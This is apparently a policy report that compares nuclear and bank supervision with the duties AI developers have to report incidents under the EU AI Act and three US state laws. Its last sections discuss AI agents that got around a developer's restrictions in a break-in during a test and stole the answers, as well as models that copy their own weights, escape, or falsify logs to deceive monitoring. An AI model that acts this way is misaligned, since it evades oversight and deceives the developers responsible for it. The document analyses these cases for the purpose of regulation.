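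A resident inspector can't read every document or inspect every pipe, so the NRC also depends on employees to speak up. Federal law forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. A punished worker can ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and back pay, and the NRC can penalise the employer. Under NRC policy, the employer gets credit for correcting the problem only if it provides a remedy for the worker and addresses the wider climate for raising concerns. In July 2026 the agency clarified when it would consider fining employers in such cases, according to its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026).

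This protection failed at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Workers who raised safety concerns there in the 1990s faced harassment and retaliation, and the NRC was slow to respond. In 1996, with all three of the site's reactors shut down, the agency ordered the owner to bring in an independent third party to oversee how it handled employee concerns. The next year the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine. An outside monitor could ask employees whether they felt free to speak again, which the agency could not have learned from a fine alone.

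### Pressure from other plant owners

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years, grade it, and send a confidential report to its owner. INPO also shares lessons from events at one plant with all the others.

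In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why competitors agreed to this. A severe accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every company had a stake in the worst operator's performance. INPO told chief executives in front of their peers how their plants compared. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Executives who might have fought a government inspector over the wording of a rule found it harder to dismiss criticism from people who ran reactors themselves.

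Rees also described the limits of peer pressure. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC used its strongest power and ordered the plant to shut down, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing account of the company's management. This time the peer pressure worked, and the company's top executives soon left.

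Frontier AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to police one another, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all. But a rival's engineer could learn a great deal of commercial value inside an AI laboratory. An engineer from one nuclear plant can spend two weeks inside another without learning much of use to a competitor, because plants seldom compete over secret technology. INPO's confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether a plant's grade is too generous.

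### How much do inspectors miss?

The number of violations on record depends on how many a plant commits and how many of them are noticed by inspectors. Jonathan Feinstein (1989) tried to separate the two in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, using NRC inspection records and the inspectors' names.

Suppose, for example, that two inspectors each make 100 visits to similar plants. One finds violations on 40 visits and the other on 20. Because the plants are similar, there should have been violations on about 40 of the second inspector's visits too, so that inspector missed at least half of them. The first inspector may also have missed some. Feinstein used a statistical model to make this kind of comparison while allowing for differences between plants.

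One study of nuclear plant inspections found that inspectors differed considerably in how many violations they detected, and that they missed a substantial number. The result depends on the study's model accounting for any tendency to send the best inspectors to the worst plants, and the data predate the current oversight process. Even so, the finding is a problem for any system that escalates enforcement according to recorded violations, because a plant with an observant inspector could face tougher enforcement while a worse plant with a less observant one did not. Rotating inspectors and sending in specialist teams would reduce this unfairness, and an AI regulator with only a few inspectors would have the same reason to rotate them.

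Later research suggests that commercial incentives matter too. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that regulated utilities had sold to companies that competed in electricity markets. She compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that were not sold. Safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner profits from preventing the faults that cause shutdowns. A frontier AI developer may not have this incentive to prevent a model from escaping an internal test, because its public products can keep earning money throughout.

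Neither study measured whether plants become safer or more candid when they get credit for finding their own problems, and the best evidence on that comes from cases where plants were not candid.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked plants with a certain type of reactor about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. The company overstated how thoroughly its staff had already inspected the lid and did not make clear that deposits of boric acid had blocked their view of part of it.

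NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure water. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to wait.

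The oversight process was supposed to reward good plants with lighter inspection, and it had rated Davis-Besse a good performer while the plant was hiding a problem. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that this reputation had led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Inspectors on site had seen signs of leaking acid and corrosion but had not understood how serious they were.

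The penalties came later and were much larger than usual. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted making false statements and agreed to pay $28 million. Juries later convicted two former employees. The company had also spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity during a two-year shutdown.

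FirstEnergy therefore lost far more than it could have saved by delaying an inspection for a few weeks. But its staff probably did not expect to find a hole, and a company that underestimates a danger will also underestimate what it has to lose by hiding it. The NRC could have ordered the inspection in 2001 without proving that anyone had lied, instead of relying on the company's assurances.

### TEPCO's falsified records

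In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was suspected of falsifying inspection records in 29 cases at three plants. In many of these cases, staff in the late 1980s and 1990s had found cracks in equipment inside the reactors and left them out of their reports. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for inspection.

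An engineer who had worked for a contractor, General Electric, reported the falsification to the government in 2000. Officials took two years to make the falsification public, relied heavily on TEPCO's cooperation, and revealed the engineer's identity to the company. This gave others reason to fear being exposed if they reported a problem.

The rules had also discouraged honest reporting. Japan had no agreed method for deciding whether a reactor could safely run with a small crack, and in practice expected old equipment to meet the standard for new. Engineers who thought a crack was harmless could report it and face a long shutdown, or say nothing. After the scandal, the government introduced standards for judging which flaws a reactor could safely run with. An AI law that required developers to suspend a model after every anomaly would give their engineers a similar reason to misclassify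 anomalies.

The 2002 scandal led to resignations and shutdowns, but it did not expose everything TEPCO had hidden. In late 2006 the regulator ordered power companies to search their past records, and in 2007 TEPCO disclosed many more falsifications. It also revealed that control rods had slipped out of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978 and started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction that lasted for hours. The company had hidden the event for almost 29 years. During that time other plants could not learn from it, and similar accidents happened at other Japanese reactors.

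### What has changed since 2025?

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to revise its reactor oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. Congress had already called for more efficient inspections in the 2024 ADVANCE Act. The agency has since changed its inspections far more than its penalties. Its revised Enforcement Policy, which took effect in February 2026, keeps the credits for identifying and correcting problems and clarifies how to apply them (NRC, 2026).

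The cuts to inspection began in 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for larger changes. Together with the 2025 cuts and planned cuts to security inspections, these changes lower baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but they take on some work that visiting specialists used to do. Inspectors will do more work remotely and write up fewer minor findings.

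The agency will also phase out the mock attacks it runs to test plants' guards. By 2028, plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC argues that plants have become much safer since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. Both points have some merit. An inspection that finds nothing year after year may be a poor use of a specialist's time, and the system keeps its most distinctive part, the resident inspectors. But an inspection may find little because plants prepare for it, and they may prepare less once it stops.

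Specialist teams will now inspect plants' corrective action programmes every three years, with two fewer members and a narrower scope, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The agency is lenient towards low-level violations because it judges that a plant's programme works. With fewer checks, it will base that judgement on older and more limited evidence.

It will also be harder to tell whether the reforms are working. Low-level violations at reactors fell from 457 in the 2024 fiscal year to 364 in 2025, a drop of 20 per cent. Plants may have improved, or inspectors may have found fewer violations because they examined fewer items. If the agency treats the lower count as proof of better performance and cuts inspections again, it could repeat its Davis-Besse mistake across the whole industry. As with the EPA's new policy, better evidence would come from measures that depend less on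 inspection, such as unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures.

The commissioners authorised staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly, and asked for an assessment of the combined changes, due in December 2028. After that, staff will consider whether to update the NRC's agreement with INPO.

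## What has bank supervision shown about quiet correction and late escalation?

American bank regulators, like the NRC, assign permanent teams to the largest institutions they oversee and settle most problems without a fine. Unlike the NRC, which publishes its inspection reports, they keep most of their findings secret. Three federal agencies share the work. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks.

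### From a private finding to closure

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall rating. When they find a weakness, they usually start with a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written instruction to fix it.

| Step | What it does | Can the public see it? |
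|---|---|---|
| Observation | Suggests an improvement, without binding the bank | No |
| Matter requiring attention | Tells the bank to fix a weakness by a stated time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The Federal Reserve's version for serious and urgent weaknesses | No |
| Informal agreement | Commits the bank to specific repairs, often in a memorandum of understanding | Usually not |
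| Formal order | Binds the bank legally, through a written agreement or a cease-and-desist order | Yes |
| Fine | Punishes the bank or an individual | Yes |
| Removal | Bars a manager or director from banking | Yes |
| Closure | Ends the bank's business, normally with the FDIC taking over as receiver | Yes |

According to the Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024), under Federal Reserve guidance an overall rating of 3 generally leads to an informal agreement and a 4 or 5 to a formal order. Examiners can skip steps if a problem is serious. Removing a manager takes more proof, because the agency must show both misconduct and either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

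### What secrecy protects

The worst side effect of disclosing a bank's problems is a run. The FDIC normally insures only the first $250,000 in an account. If depositors with more than that learned that examiners doubted the bank's access to cash, they might withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have fixed the problem. Secrecy removes most of this danger. A bank can show examiners an embarrassing internal report without alarming depositors, and under a 2006 law it can give them legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold those documents from others.

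Secrecy also protects supervisors who are slow to act. Depositors, journalists and most legislators can't ask why a bank has left a weakness uncorrected for three years if they don't know that examiners found it.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, studied what happened after a 1989 law required regulators to publish their formal orders. Regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could also see. But uninsured deposits fell at banks that received orders, especially when the news media covered them, and these banks failed sooner even though their capital and asset quality improved. The law came during a banking crisis and also gave regulators stronger powers, so publicity may not explain the whole increase in enforcement. Still, the study suggests that publicity makes regulators act faster and their actions more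 dangerous for banks. An agency might get some of the increase in speed without the added danger by publishing how long its findings stay open, without naming the banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. Its assets grew by 198 per cent from 2019 to 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion.

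The bank and its holding company had 31 open findings that day, 12 of them in the more urgent category, according to the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure.

| Year opened | Findings still open at the failure | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | Technology controls |
| 2020 | 2 | Computer security |
| 2021 | 12 | Liquidity (6), technology, data and suppliers (4), lending (2) |
| 2022 | 15 | Technology and security (7), the board, audit and risk management (3), money laundering controls (2), interest rate risk (1), other (2) |
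| 2023 | 1 | Outside suppliers |

Examiners had noticed a great deal, but until 2021 they rated the bank's liquidity "strong" and its overall condition "satisfactory". On 2 November 2021 they issued six findings on how it managed liquidity, including weak stress tests and a weak plan for raising emergency cash. That autumn they considered rating the holding company's governance deficient, but decided they lacked enough support because a previous team had called the company satisfactory only months earlier.

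On 31 May 2022 the examiners issued urgent findings on the board, internal audit and the risk management programme. On 17 August they lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3, but its liquidity rating only from 1 to 2, which still counted as satisfactory. The supervisors then planned a memorandum of understanding but delayed it, partly to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. In December the team warned senior officials that clients had already moved out a net $49 billion that year. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the downgrade.

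The bank also had reason to doubt that its supervisors would carry out their threats. In 2021 supervisory staff told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they didn't think policymakers would pursue it. Scholz's tit-for-tat strategy works only if firms believe such threats.

Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many findings as the average bank in its supervisory group. The Federal Reserve's procedures listed ten factors for examiners to weigh before escalating, including the number and importance of open findings, but did not specify how many open findings warranted escalation. GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

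### Why did the supervisors wait?

In interviews for the Federal Reserve's review, staff described pressure after 2018 to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required this. The Federal Reserve System's supervision staff also shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

Others have disputed this account. *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, then hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct an outside review. Its first findings, described in Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), were that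 staff knew or should have known about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law easing rules for mid-sized banks had not caused the delays. In a second set of findings, the reviewers blamed divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

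Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) say deregulation was a key contributing factor and accuse Starling of a conflict of interest. The Federal Reserve did not release the full report when the first findings came out in September 2026, so outsiders could not check its evidence.

The accounts disagree about why the examiners were cautious, but in all of them the examiners saw weaknesses and failed to get them fixed in time. The caution predates the 2018 law. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog points out that a review after the 2008 financial crisis had already found that supervisors were risk-averse and slow to act without a consensus. An examiner who acts early can expect a complaint from the bank the same week, while the harm from waiting appears only if the bank fails, and then many officials share the blame.

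### Taking the decision out of supervisors' hands

Congress had tried to solve this problem in 1991. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators had let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, which increased the final losses. The new law introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts. Regulators usually compare it with the bank's assets, weighted for risk. The table gives one of several ratios that determine a bank's category.

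| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No restriction |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to under 10% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Faces further measures, such as orders to raise capital or dismiss directors |
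| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test, tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Normally goes to a receiver within 90 days |

The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone behaved badly, and a bank's owners can see in advance what will happen if they let its capital fall. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law took effect without taking on more credit risk to compensate. But banks were recovering from a recession in those years and would probably have rebuilt some capital anyway.

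These triggers are weak because a bank's capital can look healthy until shortly before it fails. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had a core capital ratio of 12 per cent, above the average for similar-sized banks. Accounting rules allowed it to leave out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Signature Bank of New York, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, had a ratio of 10 per cent, and prompt corrective action did not require either bank to do anything.

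GAO therefore asked Congress to consider triggers based on other measures, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion, arguing that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to deal with new risks. FDIC officials thought that more triggers would cost little to introduce and would help banks avoid repeating past mistakes, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one.

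A time-based trigger avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to predict which risk will matter. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider escalating a serious finding if a bank had not corrected it by the end of an examination cycle. Signature Bank received recommendations about its liquidity in 2018 and never resolved them. Under the new guidance, examiners would have had to consider escalating in 2019. Instead, the FDIC took no enforcement action until the day before the bank failed. GAO noted that the guidance required examiners only to consider escalation, and the FDIC said it would make escalation the expected response. A strict deadline creates a risk that examiners will close a finding early, or never open it, to avoid a confrontation. The NRC's action matrix lowers this risk a little by also counting measurements such as unplanned shutdowns.

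### Does it matter who supervises, and how closely?

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence that discretion produces inconsistent results. Many state-chartered banks have federal and state examiners who take turns on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule is fixed, differences in how the two treat the same bank can't be explained by tougher examiners choosing worse banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures.

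The rotation makes the difference in ratings convincing, but it does not prove that every tough rating was correct. The link with failures is weaker evidence because states also differ in their economies. A bank that receives a different rating every year may wait for the more lenient examiner instead of making an expensive correction.

Closer supervision appears to reduce risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how supervisors spent their time. The largest few banks in each Federal Reserve district received extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might rank tenth in another, so the study compared these banks with similar ones elsewhere that received less attention. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, but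 grew as fast and were as profitable. By contrast, supervisors spent fewer hours on Silicon Valley Bank from 2017 to 2020, while it grew rapidly.

The results for formal orders are more mixed. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2017), in *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, studied American banks from 2000 to 2010. After orders concerning their financial safety, banks held a smaller share of risky assets and had fewer bad loans, but their capital did not rise. Regulators issue these orders to troubled banks, some of which would have reduced their risks anyway. Even if the orders caused the changes, the result suggests that an order can stop a bank from adding to its risks without making it better able to absorb the losses it already has, which is a reason to escalate while the bank can still raise money.

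### The move to material financial risk

Since 2025 the agencies have made it harder for examiners to issue findings. Under the Federal Reserve memo *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), examiners who see a threat to a bank's safety may issue a matter requiring attention only if the weakness has done significant harm to the bank's finances or has a significant probability of doing so. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, which the memo defines as substantially higher than significant. The OCC and FDIC adopted a similar approach in a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). Their examiners may also issue a finding for a breach of banking law (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

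Supporters argue that examiners had neglected the risks that make banks fail. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, banks had complained for years about inconsistent findings and criticism unrelated to financial risk or clear breaches of law. Silicon Valley Bank's record partly supports the argument, because 15 of its 31 open findings concerned technology, data or suppliers, and only one directly concerned interest rate risk.

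Fortune's *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision* reports that Michael Barr, who oversaw the 2023 review and held Bowman's post before her, warned that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before it was too late. Weak management and poor planning often come before financial losses. When examiners criticised the bank's liquidity planning in November 2021, interest rates were still near zero and the bank had not yet suffered the large losses on its bonds, so they might have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm. By late 2022 they could have done so easily, because the memo counts a loss that would leave a bank less than well capitalised at market values. The new test might therefore have discouraged examiners from raising the problem in 2021, even if it helped them focus on it in 2022.

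It also does little to shorten the delay between a finding and stronger action, which was the main failure in this case. The higher standard for enforcement could lengthen that delay. Bowman has cut the supervision division by about 30 per cent, but examination teams must now send senior officials a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. These reports could expose hesitation sooner if senior officials want to hear about it.

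Under the Federal Reserve memo, banks also benefit from finding their own problems. If a bank identifies a weakness that would justify a finding and promptly begins a reasonable repair, examiners will normally record only a non-binding observation. The NRC treats low-level violations similarly, but it requires the plant to restore compliance. If the bank's repair stalls, the examiner has to start again with a formal finding.

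Examiners must also normally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless they have judged those auditors ineffective. They judged Silicon Valley Bank's auditors ineffective in 2022, after the bank had outgrown its controls. As at Davis-Besse, regulators can trust a company's own checks only as far as their latest review of those checks justifies.

### When fear of fines produces too many reports

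Banks must also report customers' transactions that look like money laundering. A bank that fails to report one can face a heavy fine, while the law protects it from lawsuits over the reports it files. Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how large fines can make these reports less informative.

Suppose a bank sees 100 transactions that each have a 20 per cent chance of being criminal, and 10,000 that each have a 0.1 per cent chance. Each report costs $200 to prepare, and for simplicity the bank expects to pay a fine for every criminal transaction it fails to report. If the fine is $100,000, ignoring a low-risk transaction costs $100 on average, which is less than the cost of a report, so the bank reports only the 100 riskier ones. If the fine rises to $1 million, that average rises to $1,000, and the bank reports all 10,100.

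If the authorities can investigate 100 reports, they find about 20 criminal transactions under the smaller fine. Under the larger fine, they receive reports of all 30 criminal transactions but can't tell which reports those are. If they investigate 100 reports at random, they will find 0.3 criminal transactions on average. In practice, investigators can sort reports by amount or by customer, so the loss would be smaller.

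Takáts found that this matched what happened in the United States, where reports rose sharply as fines increased, but money laundering prosecutions fell. Other causes may have contributed, such as investigators' shift towards terrorism after 2001. Takáts proposes smaller fines for missed reports and a fee for each report filed, so that banks have a reason to decide which transactions deserve attention. A fee would work badly for AI incidents, since developers file few reports and have strong reasons to file none. But heavy fines combined with a vague definition of an incident could still overwhelm a small AI office with trivial notices.

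### Half off for a voluntary disclosure

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American economic sanctions, halves the starting penalty in the most serious cases if a company voluntarily discloses its violation. Without disclosure, its enforcement guidelines start from the legal maximum, which under the main sanctions law is generally twice the value of the transaction. In such a case, the starting penalty for a bank that made a forbidden payment of $1 million would be $2 million if the office caught it and $1 million if the bank reported the payment itself. The office then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation and the bank's record.

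By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, halving the penalty for companies that disclose a violation is enough to induce disclosure only if the company sees at least a 50 per cent chance of discovery. A bank that faces a full penalty of $2 million and puts the chance at 30 per cent expects to pay $600,000 if it stays silent, less than the $1 million it would pay if it disclosed.

Many payments that violate sanctions are fairly likely to be discovered, because a transfer often passes through several banks and each must report any payment it blocks or rejects under the sanctions. But the guidelines give no discount for voluntary disclosure if another company had to report the same transaction because it blocked or rejected it, even if the disclosure came first. The 50 per cent discount is therefore available mainly for violations that no other bank stopped. Those violations are the least likely to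 be discovered, so the discount is least likely to persuade a bank to disclose them.

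## What must AI companies report, and what can regulators do to them?

Bank examiners have many options between privately criticizing a bank and closing it. Frontier AI regulators have several intermediate options in Europe but almost none in the United States.

Four laws require developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act has required this since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. Most of that law also applies from 1 January 2027, but its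 duties on safety plans and audits start later, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The three state laws share most of their wording and differ mainly in their deadlines, their penalties and who receives the reports (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
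|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident", mostly actual harm | A "critical safety incident", in four categories | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
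| Follow-up powers | Demand information, evaluate the model, request repairs, restrict or withdraw the model | None for the office | The office can make rules requiring more information | None for the agency; yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
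| Treatment of the report | Confidential; the code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt; the office must consider sending it to the Attorney General | Exempt; the Attorney General receives it directly |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

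### A European definition written for products

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Providers of these models must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

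The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A system is a product such as a chatbot, while a model is the trained network inside it.

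This definition is fairly broad for ordinary products. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient dies, the provider probably has to report the death in Europe. The American laws would probably not require a report, because nobody lost control of the model and only one person died.

The definition works less well for dangers that come from the model itself. If thieves copy a model's weights, no product has malfunctioned, and months may pass before anyone uses the stolen model to cause harm. The Commission therefore reads the duty more widely, to include serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's computers.

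This reading makes sense for safety because a warning is most useful before the thieves act. But the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and a provider could contest a fine by arguing that theft is not among the four results the Act lists. Until the EU's Court of Justice decides, companies can't be sure whether they must report a breach that has not yet hurt anyone.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, settles part of this uncertainty for companies that signed it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code sets the following deadlines for a first report.

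| Event | Days after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Like the NRC's two-part reports on nuclear plants, this lets a company report an incident before it understands the cause.

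The code also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is much weaker than use immunity, which would stop the regulator from using the report as evidence. If a report shows that the provider skipped a safety measure, the Commission can still open a case about that failure.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Lawmakers wanted to avoid regulating laboratories, but the Hugging Face break-in began in a test.

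On a narrow reading of Article 55, a provider does not have to report on a model it has never released. The article applies to providers, and the Act defines a provider by what it places on the market or puts into service. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, supports this reading by stating that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

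Supporters of a wider reading point out that Article 55 also tells providers to assess risks from the development of their models. They can add that an agent that breaks into another company's systems has affected someone else's rights, so its use was no longer purely internal. The exclusion for testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such tests as planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

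For a model that never reaches the market, the narrow reading seems to fit the text better, even though the wider one better serves the purpose of the reporting duty. Many incidents will be harder to classify. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents in the Hugging Face case used an unreleased OpenAI model and another model called GPT-5.6 Sol. If a released model and an unreleased one cause harm together, a provider could accept that it must report on the first but deny that it must report on the second, although the regulator would need to know about both.

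The Commission may be able to examine a model even when its provider has no clear duty to report on it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That power does little to help officials find incidents, because they first need a reason to look at a particular model.

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

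The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of such models today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers of these models must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
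2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

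These thresholds exclude some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's best model, the developer does not have to report the theft under the first category until someone is hurt. If an agent acting alone destroys $400 million of business records, the loss is too small for the second category, at least as Arnold and Llerena read it. They object that the government and the public will already know about any harm that reaches this scale.

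The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and stole the answers to a test. This could count as deception, but the agents may have used every available means without hiding anything. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

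The focus on deception can lead to different treatment of equally dangerous incidents. Suppose one model falsifies a log entry to hide an escape, while another escapes openly and leaves a complete record. The second escape might be just as dangerous, but its developer has a better argument for not reporting it.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. It would have covered the theft or escape of a model's weights and models acting on their own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

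The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. A start-up below that threshold could train a very capable model with investors' money and face no fine under these laws for failing to report an incident.

### When does the deadline start?

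In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument.

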